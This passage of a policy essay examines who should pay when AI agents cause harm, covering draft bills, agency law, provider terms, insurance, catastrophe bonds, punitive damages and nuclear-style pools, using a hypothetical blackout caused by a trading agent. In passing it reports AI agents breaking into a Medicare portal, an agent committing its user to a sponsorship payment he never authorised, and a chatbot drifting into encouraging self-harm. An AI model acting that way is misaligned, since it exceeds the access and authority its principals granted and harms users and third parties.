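The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from early December, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Its sponsors are the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. The liability clause fits the Medicare portal case closely, but whether such a clause would help Services Australia depends on whether it covers the cost of an investigation when nothing is broken,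 and whether reasonable care is a defence. The word "unintended" does not settle the question of reasonable care, because harm caused by a careless developer is also unintended. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Vietnam already has a no-fault rule in its AI law, which the National Assembly passed in December 2025 and which took effect in March 2026. The deployer of a high-risk AI system must compensate victims even if everyone ran the system according to the rules. The deployer can then recover the money from the developer if their contract allows it. This is close to the reverse of the ARCH Act, which exempts operators and forbids developers to pass the cost on to them. The Vietnamese rule helps victims by giving them a local defendant who is easy to identify. In a disaster like the blackout, though, that defendant would be the trading firm, which has $200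 million. The families could not get at the developer's $10 billion unless the firm had negotiated a right to recover from the developer or they had some other claim.

### Innovation, open models and losses too large to pay

Critics fear that strict liability would stop useful products from being built. *How Should AI Liability Work?*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that America's expansive liability system already keeps many products from existing. Its main example is a groundskeeper who developed cancer after a spill of the weedkiller Roundup. A San Francisco jury awarded him $289 million, which later rulings cut to about $21 million, although the US environmental regulator considered the weedkiller's active ingredient an unlikely cause of cancer. The science was more divided than the essay suggests, because the World Health Organization's cancer agency had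 classed the ingredient as probably carcinogenic in 2015. Still, the example shows a weakness in strict liability, since a jury that no longer has to decide whether the defendant took enough care must still decide what caused the harm, and can get that wrong too.

LawAI, commenting on an earlier Californian bill, replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a product that does more good than harm should survive. This reply is incomplete, because a developer pays for all the harm but cannot charge for all the good. Suppose that in each of the four electricity markets the agent also brings $2 million of benefit to people who pay the developer nothing. Entering the third market would then do more good than harm, since $3 million of profit and $2 million of wider benefit exceed $4 million of harm, but the developer would still stop at two. A government could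 correct this with a subsidy, which seems fairer than leaving the cost with the people who are injured. The objection is also weaker against the ARCH Act than against strict liability in general, because a product that never comes near a catastrophe would not trigger the Act.

Open models are a more difficult case, because a developer that publishes weights cannot monitor how people use them, send out a repair or withdraw the model after the first accident. Five years of strict liability for other people's versions might persuade companies to stop publishing, and researchers and small firms would then depend on a few large providers. Supporters of the bill can answer that it affects only developers above the computing threshold, and that a company that chooses an irreversible release should bear the risk. That argument is persuasive for models that could plausibly kill hundreds of people.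 However, a foreign developer with no assets in the state could ignore the judgment and keep publishing.

The most serious objection is that most developers could not pay for harm on the scale that the institute's own summary describes, which no victim, deployer or insurer can absorb either. To discourage companies from moving risky work into a subsidiary with few assets, the bill extends liability to a parent that manages the development of the models from day to day. But if the whole group lacks the money, victims go uncompensated and deterrence is weaker too. Suppose the $4 million of expected harm in each electricity market comes from a 1 in 7,500 chance of a $30 billion blackout. A developer with $10 billion could lose no more than that, so it would treat the risk in each market as costing about $1.3 million a year and enter three markets instead of two. Compulsory insurance or punitive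 damages might close part of the gap. Even without them, the developer would stay out of the fourth market, which it would have entered under negligence.

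## Users, operators and the AI system itself

In the blackout case, the trading firm may look like the obvious party to sue because it decided to let an AI agent trade electricity, gave the agent access to the market, and would have kept the savings. Lawmakers disagree about how far such a firm should be liable. Vietnam makes the operator of a high-risk system compensate victims first, while the American AI LEAD Act would let many operators drop out of a case if the developer could pay. A similar question arose long before AI, because businesses have always worked through people they cannot watch all day.

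### Vicarious liability and the law of agency

If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the driver's employer, even if the employer trained and supervised the driver perfectly. A court asks whether the driver was an employee (or in a similar position) and whether the wrong was closely enough connected with the job. The employer is usually still liable if the driver made a short detour to buy lunch, but not if the driver took the van away for the weekend, which lawyers call a frolic. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a grudge against the company.

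A business is not usually liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor. A family that hires a plumbing company does not pay when the plumber floods the flat below, unless, for example, the family chose the company carelessly. The main difference between an employee and a contractor is control. An employer can tell employees how to do the work, whereas a customer tells a contractor only what result it wants.

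Agency law governs when one person (the agent) can act for another (the principal), for example by signing a contract. The principal is bound if it gave the agent authority, or if its own conduct led the other party to believe that it had.

The American Law Institute's Restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, as the law firm Dickinson Wright explains. An AI agent is therefore not an agent in this legal sense, and a company cannot say that its software acted outside the scope of its employment. The ruling on Air Canada's chatbot is consistent with this, as is the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in the Perplexity case that the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers. In a lawsuit against OpenAI under California's computer-fraud and unfair-competition laws, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology similarly argues that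 the company cannot escape the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it". OpenAI is contesting the suit.

Treating AI as an instrument resolves more questions in contract law than in tort law. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, a company can be bound by a deal its software made even if no human reviewed it. But a person is not automatically liable when their instrument injures someone. If a car's brakes fail without warning, for example, the driver is normally liable only if they were careless. A court could therefore treat everything the trading agent did as the firm's own act and still find that the firm owed nothing.

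### Comparing an AI agent with an employee

A court would have to treat the AI agent as something like an employee to make the operator pay without proof that the operator itself was careless. In some ways, an operator has more control over an AI agent than over its staff, because it can limit the agent's permissions, record each action and stop the agent at any time. But the operator did not train the model and may be unable to inspect it, and the developer may update the model without asking.

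The scope of the task also supports comparing AI agents to employees. Employees who go on a frolic have purposes of their own, such as a holiday or revenge, but most of the AI agents in the 2026 intrusions were still trying to finish the job they had been given. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal, for example, was looking for data on medical spending, which was its assignment. Its conduct resembles that of an overzealous debt collector who threatens a customer, and courts often hold the employer liable in such cases. If courts applied the employee test to AI agents, operators would be liable for much of what those agents do without approval.

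Asking who benefits is less helpful for assigning liability, because the usual argument that whoever profits from an activity should bear its risks applies to both parties. The trading firm gains from lower costs, and the developer earns fees from the firm and from every other customer.

The comparison fails because software cannot itself commit a legal wrong for the operator to answer for. A court could instead ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been liable. That test would work well for a break-in but would be harder to apply to thousands of electricity trades made within seconds, since no human trader works that way and there is no ordinary standard of care to use. The comparison gives a legislature good reason to consider making operators pay, but applying it would stretch existing doctrine a long way.

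A company that supplies AI can be an agent without any such difficulty. Dickinson Wright gives the example of *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed a job applicant's discrimination claim against a vendor of hiring software to go ahead. The applicant argued that the vendor, which is a legal person and has money, had acted as the employers' agent.

### Liability according to who planned the harmful step

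In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) suggests looking at how a person and an AI system divided the planning. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people act together when their plans fit together and each adjusts to the other. Yao accepts that AI systems do not share intentions in this way, but thinks users often rely on them as if they did.

A court would use the system's log, the record of its instructions, actions and approvals, to classify the particular step that caused the harm:

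| How the planning was divided | Example | Legal comparison | Who would mainly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person directs each step | An ordinary search query | A tool | The developer, if the tool is defective |
| The person sets a goal and the AI chooses the means | An agent arranges meetings | An independent contractor | The developer or operator that left the agent unconstrained |
| The AI advises and the person acts | Lawyers file court cases that ChatGPT invented | A professional relying on a consultant | The professional, or the developer if it hid the uncertainty |
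| The AI replaces the person's goal with another | A companion chatbot drifts into encouraging self-harm | An employee on a frolic | The developer, under product liability |

The court would need to determine whether the agent had pursued a person's goal by a bad method or had replaced that goal with another. It would ask whether a person had set an overall goal and whether recorded steps connected that goal to the harmful act. It would also check whether the act was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent had asked for confirmation before doing something irreversible, legally significant or likely to affect others.

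In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

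Heyneman had set a goal, and buying a sponsorship is a recognisable way of getting into such an event. If the log showed that the agent chose the sponsorship for that reason, it had selected a means to his goal and had not replaced the goal. But Heyneman had not picked the contacts or the terms, and a request for meetings does not authorise a five-figure payment. Under Yao's framework, he should therefore not automatically bear the loss. The developer, the operator or the supplier of the agent's tools could be liable if it let the agent make such commitments without a spending limit or a request for approval. Heyneman would bear more of the loss if he had knowingly let the agent sign contracts without restriction.

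This result seems fair, but the contractor comparison doesn't fully support it. When a customer escapes liability for a contractor's mistake, the contractor pays. Here the "contractor" is software with no money, so Yao moves the liability to the company behind it, comparing that company to someone who equipped a contractor with dangerous tools. Holding the company liable requires a separate finding that it was careless or that its product was defective. The framework also doesn't settle whether the organisers could have held Heyneman to the sponsorship, which is a question of contract law.

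The framework also adds little when one company fills every role. In the Medicare portal case, OpenAI was the developer, the operator and the user, so a court would not need to divide liability among the three roles. In the blackout case, the framework protects the employee who typed a lawful instruction, but the firm and the developer would still argue over which of them should have required approval for dangerous trades.

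Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, doubt that courts can always separate the person's contribution from the AI's. When the two cannot be separated, they recommend strict liability for the enterprise or no-fault schemes for particular sectors. Yao would keep the fault inquiry and hold a missing or incomplete log against the company that controlled it. This rule is useful because a company could otherwise protect itself by keeping poor records. But even a perfect log can show only what happened, and the parties may still disagree about who should have prevented it. Yao also concedes that people may get used to approval requests and click through them, which would weaken the proposal's main safeguard.

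### What provider contracts can change

Dickinson Wright did not name the provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, but the description fits Meta's Commercial Terms, which took effect on 30 October 2026. Under those terms, business customers "assume any and all risks" of the AI features and the resulting content, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*. Separate terms require them to reimburse Meta for claims arising from its Business Agents. If an agent misstates a shop's refund policy on WhatsApp, the shop may have to deal with the shopper's claim and pay for Meta's defence.

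Other providers' terms are partly similar. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 made business customers "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and required them to cover claims related to applications they had built. A newer version took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. Anthropic promises to cover claims against its customers only if they concern intellectual property. Customers must cover claims against Anthropic that relate to data they supplied or to breaches of its usage policy. Since 12 November, that policy has required human oversight of high-impact decisions affecting people's rights and wellbeing, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). A business that skips this oversight may therefore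 have to pay Anthropic's legal costs as well as its own.

None of these terms binds an injured stranger, because a contract can take rights away only from people who agreed to it. The families in country C never accepted the developer's terms, so they can sue the developer as if the clause did not exist. Similarly, Meta told users of Moltbook, its social network for AI agents, that they are solely responsible for what their agents do. This helps Meta in a dispute with a user, but it does not decide whether someone defamed by an agent can sue Meta, so the headline *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* overstates the effect of these terms.

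The clauses matter more once the developer has paid the victims, because it can then seek reimbursement from its customer. A promise from the trading firm to cover $10 billion would be worth at most $200 million. A large bank's promise might shift the entire loss to the bank, which is one reason the Future of Life Institute's model bill would void such promises for catastrophic harm.

Contracts also limit what an operator can recover from a developer. Anthropic's terms cap most of each side's liability at the fees paid in the previous 12 months, and the cap covers negligence and strict product liability as far as the law allows. If the trading firm had paid $2 million a year for a model on these terms, it could recover at most $2 million from the developer, or one cent for every dollar it would pay the victims if it gave them everything it had.

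Users who are harmed are in a weaker position than strangers because they accepted the provider's terms. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for the actions Claude takes for them. Courts do not enforce every such clause. In Britain, for example, a business cannot use a contract to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has set out more clearly who is responsible for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if a company takes responsibility for how it drives. This company, the "authorised self-driving entity", will typically be the manufacturer or the software developer. It must be of good repute and have sound finances, and the government can fine it or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle does not drive safely and legally.

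The Act calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge". While the vehicle is driving itself, that person generally cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives, for example if it runs a red light. They must still arrange insurance and take over when the vehicle gives them a proper warning. If nobody on board is in charge, as in a driverless taxi, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

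This protection concerns criminal offences. Compensation comes mainly under a separate 2018 Act, which makes the vehicle's insurer pay the victim without proof that anyone was at fault, so the victim does not have to investigate the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. The government planned to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

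A similar law for AI agents could require a named company to accept responsibility before an agent trades electricity or controls medical equipment. Such a law would be harder to write for a general system. The safety standard for self-driving vehicles is based on a careful and competent human driver, but no single occupation provides an equivalent standard for an agent that both does accounts and runs a warehouse. Lawmakers would probably have to name the responsible company separately for each dangerous use.

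### Making the AI system a legal person

A more radical answer is to make the AI system itself liable. In a 2017 resolution, which Mukherjee and Chang cite, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating a special legal status for robots in the long run, with the most sophisticated becoming "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year. The Commission did not take up the idea, and by 2020 the Parliament itself opposed giving AI systems legal personality.

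Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish two kinds of legal person. The law recognises human beings as persons because of what they are, whereas it created companies as persons mainly as a convenient way to organise liabilities among people. The case for AI personhood as a liability rule, under which an AI would have a bank account from which to pay damages, needs only the company kind. It does not depend on whether an AI could ever deserve rights like a human being's.

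Under such a rule, each AI system would hold assets or carry insurance, and its victims would sue it directly, without having to work out whether the developer, the operator or the user had been careless. A court could also treat an operator as the system's employer, because the system would be the legal wrongdoer that vicarious liability requires.

The main objection is that makers could use the AI to shield themselves from liability. Suppose the developer of the trading model sets it up as a legal person with $50 million. If the victims can sue only the model, they share $50 million after a blackout that does $30 billion of damage, and the developer keeps its $10 billion. The developer would also have much less reason to spend money on safety. The Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* makes a looser version of this point, warning that companies' lawyers could say "the AI did it" if the law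 stopped treating AI as a mere tool.

Supporters of AI personhood can reply that the law could require much more capital or insurance, in proportion to the risk, and that the developer could remain liable alongside the AI. Company law already works partly this way, since a director who personally commits a wrong can be sued along with the company. These replies address the concern about shielding developers from liability, but they also remove most of the reason for personhood. If the developer stays fully liable, the AI's legal status adds only a reserve of money, which a legislature could also provide by requiring the developer to carry insurance.

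Personhood might be more useful for an AI that no longer had an owner, such as one that kept earning money online after its developer had closed, leaving victims with no company to sue. But a court could only collect from assets it could find and seize, and it can sometimes seize property without treating it as a person. Alexander and colleagues mention an 1828 American case, *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, in which no one thought the wine had rights or duties. An AGI that owned property might also avoid causing harm in order to keep it, but this is too speculative to justify weakening the incentives of the companies that build such systems.

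Lawmakers have mostly opposed legal personhood for AI. Alexander and colleagues found that AI systems counted as objects wherever the law had settled their status, and no legislature appears to have made one a legal person since. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that rule out personhood for AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from marrying, owning property or managing companies, and would make their owners or users responsible for the harm they cause. California's ban on the autonomy defence does not change the legal status of AI.

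### The blackout case if only the operator is liable

Suppose the law treats the trading agent as the firm's employee and makes the firm alone liable for the blackout, so all the victims must share its $200 million. If deaths, injuries and damage to homes again make up $3 billion of the $30 billion loss, these victims would get about $20 million in total. Even if the law put them ahead of businesses and public bodies, they would get less than seven cents for each dollar they lost.

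The rule would also do little to prevent the blackout. If the chance of a blackout is again 1 in 7,500 a year, the expected harm is $4 million a year. But the firm can lose no more than $200 million, so its owners' expected loss is only about $27,000 a year. They would refuse to spend $100,000 even on a safeguard that removed the risk entirely, and they would pay very little extra for a safer model. The developer would face no claim and would have little financial reason to offer a safer model.

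A bank with $50 billion of assets could compensate everyone in full and would have reason to spend up to $4 million a year to remove the risk. Making operators pay therefore works much better when they are rich, provided they cannot do business through a subsidiary with almost no money.

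## Insurance, caps and pooled funds

The developer in the blackout case is judgment-proof because it has only $10 billion to pay for $30 billion of damage, so victims are not fully compensated. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues that this problem is also one reason frontier developers spend too little on safety.

### Why a developer ignores losses it cannot pay

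If the chance of a blackout is 1 in 7,500 each year, the expected harm is $4 million a year, of which the developer bears only about $1.3 million. It would therefore refuse to pay $2 million a year for a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would be worth twice its price to society as a whole.

The developer has even less reason to make a blackout smaller. Suppose limiting the size of the agent's trades would confine the blackout to one region and cut the damage from $30 billion to $12 billion. The limit would reduce expected harm by $2.4 million a year. But either blackout would bankrupt the developer, so the limit would save it nothing, and a purely self-interested company would not spend even $1,000 on it.

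The largest real developers are richer than this invented one, but some disasters would bankrupt them too. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Competition makes the problem worse. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, because fear of an accident slows them down least.

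### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require developers to have insurance before they release powerful models, much as most countries require it of drivers. An insurer that covered the whole $30 billion would charge at least $4 million a year, plus something for its costs and for uncertainty. The developer would have to pay this however safe it believed its model to be. A discount for limiting the agent's trades would give the developer a reason to limit them.

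Trout expects insurers to inspect developers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules, as they have done in nuclear power. American nuclear utilities own a mutual insurer, which requires its members to join an industry body that inspects their plants. When one utility ignored warnings, this body shared them with the utility's board and the regulator, and this led to the chief executive's dismissal.

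But nobody sells enough insurance. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, says that Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million, about one six-hundredth of the damage in the blackout case. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

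### What insurers cover and exclude

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Specialised policies now cover false statements by chatbots, copyright claims and some failures of AI agents. Of the visible positions insurers had taken on individual threats, 53% covered the threat, 20% excluded it and the rest were unclear. The study relied on what insurers say publicly, so the contracts themselves probably cover less.

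Many businesses instead depend on general policies that do not mention AI. The insurance broker Aon estimates that over 90% of the AI risk insurers carry is "silent", meaning neither clearly covered nor clearly excluded. Insurers are starting to exclude this risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI this year. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Verisk is considering another exclusion for AI agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that such exclusions were a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to buy elsewhere.

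After a break-in by an AI agent, the victim may be better insured than the company that ran the agent. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, explains that a typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access whether a person or a machine was responsible. The operator's own cyber policy may not cover an attack on someone else, and its professional liability policy will generally cover only wrongful acts by the operator. A business in Hugging Face's position might therefore recover the cost of an investigation from its own insurer even if it had no claim in negligence, as might Services Australia if it had such a policy.

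### Many copies of one model

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. It can expect about ten claims a year, costing $10 million in total, and with $25 million in hand it would hardly ever run out. But suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and one hidden flaw would hit them all at once. The chance for each business is still 1%, and the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and then faces $1 billion of claims in a single week.

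Leung and colleagues found no product that covers losses of this kind when they accumulate across many insured businesses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calls the danger low or manageable for now, partly because insurers can exclude it, but predicts that it will grow quickly as businesses come to depend on a few developers. Insuring the customers of several developers would help less than it seems, because different companies' systems may share vulnerabilities, as experts pointed out at the congressional panel Keith reported on.

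*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, like those that cover hurricanes. Investors would put money into a separate fund and receive interest of 10% to 14% a year from AI developers, but would lose some or all of their money if a defined AI catastrophe happened. At those rates, five developers each paying $10 million a year could support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

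A catastrophe bond would need a definition of the catastrophe that triggers payment. If the bond pays only after a court decision, victims may wait years, but if it pays after some measurable event, the definition may not cover the disaster that happens. Investors may also hesitate because a serious AI accident would probably push down technology shares at the same time as investors lost their money on the bond.

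### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Weil, who co-wrote the bond proposal, has also suggested charging developers for a catastrophe before it happens. If an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been much worse, Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, would have the court add punitive damages for the larger risk. His formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

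S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the amount of punitive damages for one claimant.
- N is the expected harm for which nobody could practically collect compensation, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the model.
- CP is the claimant's ordinary compensation, and CT is all the expected harm for which victims could collect.
- EP measures how closely the risk of catastrophe follows the risk of the claimant's kind of accident. If precautions that halve the accidents also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they reduce it by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
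- EA is the average of this measure across all the harm for which victims could collect.

Suppose that releasing the trading agent creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of the blackout over the agent's lifetime. The developer could not pay $20 billion of the damage, so N is one-thousandth of that, or $20 million. Apart from the blackout, a reasonable person would expect the agent to cause $5 million of harm in smaller accidents. One of these cuts off a hospital's power and does $1 million of damage, so CP / CT is one-fifth. If EP is 1 for accidents like this and the average is 0.5, the hospital receives $20 million × 1/5 × 2, or $8 million, on top of its $1 million of compensation. Victims of the other accidents would share the remaining $12 million. These extra damages give the developer a reason to reduce the risk of a blackout that would bankrupt it.

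The scheme depends on small accidents, which serve as warnings, being much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that with 1,000 warnings for each catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but that with ten warnings the limit falls to ten times that loss. If the most a developer could pay were $10 billion, ten warnings would be enough for a $100 billion disaster, and so for the blackout, but far from enough for another pandemic. Trout, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), doubts that suitable warnings will be easy to find.

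Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and therefore wants courts to weight EP heavily. That makes sense in theory, but a jury would have to estimate EP and N for an event that has never happened. Weil hopes tests of models' capabilities and behaviour will provide these estimates. Honest experts could still disagree about N by a factor of a thousand, and the award would change by the same factor.

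American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. The hospital's award is eight times its compensation, but if the chance of a blackout were 1 in 100, the formula would give $80 million. Courts in many other countries do not award punitive damages. The proposal would not help Services Australia either, because a claimant with no right to ordinary compensation normally has no right to punitive damages.

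### Shared residual liability

Under Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability, if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Each one's share would depend on how risky it is, which a regulator could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The idea comes from the American state funds that protect policyholders when an insurer fails.

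Suppose the developer in the blackout case has four rivals, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. They would owe $8 billion, $6 billion, $4 billion and $2 billion. Before the accident, the rival with the largest share faces an expected cost of about $1.1 million a year from the developer's model, so it has a reason to watch that developer closely. It might share a safety tool it would otherwise keep to itself, or press for outside audits. Rivals may also be better than a regulator at spotting problems, because they build similar systems.

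Each rival would still prefer the others to do the monitoring. An audit that removed the risk would save the four of them about $2.7 million a year in total. If it cost $1.5 million, no rival would pay for it alone, so they would have to agree to split the cost. But competitors who meet to discuss one another's plans could also agree to raise prices, or adopt safety standards that mainly keep newcomers out. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably survive American antitrust law and suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. Lawmakers should limit such an exemption to safety and let a regulator see every agreement made under it.

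A reckless developer might also rely on its rivals to pay for its accidents. Friedman's simplest answer is that the rivals would pay only after the developer had used up its own money. This keeps the scheme from making the developer's incentives worse, but only pressure from its rivals could improve them. A developer with $10 billion would lose all of it whether the damage was $12 billion or $30 billion. Friedman also accepts that the scheme would do little if courts rarely held developers liable.

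### The Price-Anderson Act

American nuclear power companies have long shared the cost of possible accidents. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in reactors while guaranteeing some money for victims. Reactor owners assume all liability to the public for nuclear damage, and after a severe release of radiation they must give up most of their legal defences. The money comes in layers:

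- **Primary insurance.** Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. The average premium was about $1.5 million per site in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.
- **Retrospective premiums.** If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme contribute, wherever the accident happened. They pay up to about $158 million per reactor, and only after an accident. With 95 reactors, this comes to about $15 billion. A 5% surcharge can raise the total from both layers to about $16.3 billion.
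- **Congress.** The industry's liability ends there. Congress must consider whether victims need more, but the Act does not say where the money would come from.

These figures still hold. Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) counts 94 licensed reactors, and the 95th contributor is a closed plant in California.

Collecting all the retrospective premiums would take more than six years, because owners need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year (Congressional Research Service, *Price-Anderson Act*, 2025). No American accident has yet required them. The largest payout followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when insurers quickly advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. By comparison, the Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public.

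Trout wants a similar system for frontier AI. The developer alone would be liable for catastrophes, up to a cap and without proof of fault, and would have to carry insurance. But there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. Five developers paying $158 million each would raise only $790 million. It would also be harder to decide when the scheme should pay. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident", whereas instruments can detect a release of radiation.

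Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody can write rules that would make frontier AI safe, so developers need to bear the full cost of the risks they create.

### Whether a cap is a subsidy

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its cap an unjustified subsidy. Supporters answer that the Act gives victims an assured source of money, perhaps sooner than ordinary lawsuits would. Suppose a law capped liability for the blackout at $16.3 billion, leaving victims or taxpayers to bear the other $13.7 billion. If the chance of a blackout is 1 in 7,500 each year, the cap would be a subsidy to the industry of about $1.8 million a year compared with full liability.

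No such rule exists in practice, because bankruptcy limits what a company pays. Trout therefore argues that a cap well above a developer's assets, with compulsory insurance behind it, improves on ordinary liability. The blackout victims would get $16.3 billion instead of $10 billion. But if the developer had $100 billion in assets, the same cap would cut the victims' compensation from $30 billion to $16.3 billion.

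A cap is a fair exchange for guaranteed compensation only if it is higher than the defendant could otherwise pay and somebody has set the money aside. The shield Illinois considered met neither condition, since it would have ended some claims altogether and given victims nothing in return. Trout has a high cap in mind, and suggests that raising it far beyond $200 billion would probably make developers reduce their activity rather than take more care. Shavell's argument about activity levels implies that reducing activity may sometimes be the right result.

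A government could remove the rest of the subsidy by charging developers for it. Trout proposes that the state act as insurer of last resort, collect fees from developers, and spend them on research into reducing the risks. In the blackout case, a fair fee for covering the $13.7 billion would be about $1.8 million a year. But nobody knows the real probability, and developers would lobby for a low estimate.

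### Funds that pay without finding fault

If the law requires fault and everyone took reasonable care, neither insurers nor rival companies owe the victim anything. *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) proposes funds for such cases, modelled partly on the schemes that protect bank deposits. A victim would apply to the fund instead of suing, and the fund would pay if the harm had been unforeseeable or a lawsuit would be too complex or expensive. AI companies would contribute in advance, with riskier companies paying more. Anyone who accepted an award would give up the right to sue.

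Collecting the money in advance makes it available when victims need it, though companies may pay for accidents that never happen. Erdélyi and Erdélyi acknowledge that no-fault schemes can encourage carelessness and usually pay only part of the loss. A fund can reduce carelessness by recovering money from careless companies, but it then has to investigate fault, which takes time and money.

They also thought AI was unlikely to cause a shock large enough to empty such a fund. That assumption was reasonable in 2021 but looks weaker now. A levy of $100 million a year would take 30 years to cover the blackout's $3 billion in deaths, injuries and damage to homes. The waiver could also hurt victims, because a family that accepted a small award would lose its claim on the developer's $10 billion. It would be better for the fund to pay the family at once, take over its claim against the developer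 and pass on anything it recovered above the award.

### What each scheme would pay in the blackout case

These figures are for a case in which a court holds the developer liable and the victims can collect everything it has. They exclude the trading firm's $200 million. The no-fault fund has collected $100 million a year for ten years.

| Scheme | Total paid | Share of the $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
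| Ordinary liability | $10 billion | 33% |
| An additional $50 million insurance policy | $10.05 billion | 34% |
| A $500 million catastrophe bond | $10.5 billion | 35% |
| Weil's punitive damages | At most $10 billion | 33% |
| Shared residual liability | $30 billion, if the rivals can pay | 100% |
| A pool as large as the nuclear one | $16.3 billion | 54% |
| Nuclear contribution rates with five developers | $1.3 billion | 4% |
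| A no-fault fund alone | $1 billion | 3% |

Copying the nuclear contribution rates would leave victims far worse off than ordinary liability, because the cap would protect most of the developer's $10 billion. For five developers to cover the whole loss, each would have to contribute about $6 billion. Weil's proposal would add nothing to victims' compensation after a blackout, because it is meant to prevent one and earlier punitive awards would have gone to other people. The no-fault fund would pay the least, but it is the only option certain to pay anything if liability requires fault and nobody was at fault.

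Shared residual liability is the only scheme that could compensate everyone in full, but it depends on four companies being able to pay $20 billion. If the accident exposed a flaw that their models also had, they might face claims and falling revenue at the same time.

Lawmakers could help the worst-affected victims without raising new money by giving priority to claims for deaths, injuries and damage to homes. The developer's $10 billion would then cover all $3 billion of these losses, leaving $7 billion for businesses and public bodies, or about 26 cents for each dollar they lost. Their losses would still be heavy, but many of them can insure against power cuts.

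## When a state must answer for the harm

Few companies could pay $30 billion after a blackout, but many governments could, because they can tax and borrow. However, international law does not make a state pay merely because a company on its territory harmed people abroad. Another state can normally claim compensation only if the first state breached an international obligation, either by its own act or by failing to take reasonable steps to stop someone else. States can also agree by treaty to pay for accidents that were nobody's fault, as they have for falling satellites but not for AI.

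### When the act is the state's own

The usual starting point is the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The Commission is a United Nations body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them heavily. An act counts as a state's own in several situations, of which four matter most for AI:

- An organ of the state acted, such as a ministry, a court or the army.
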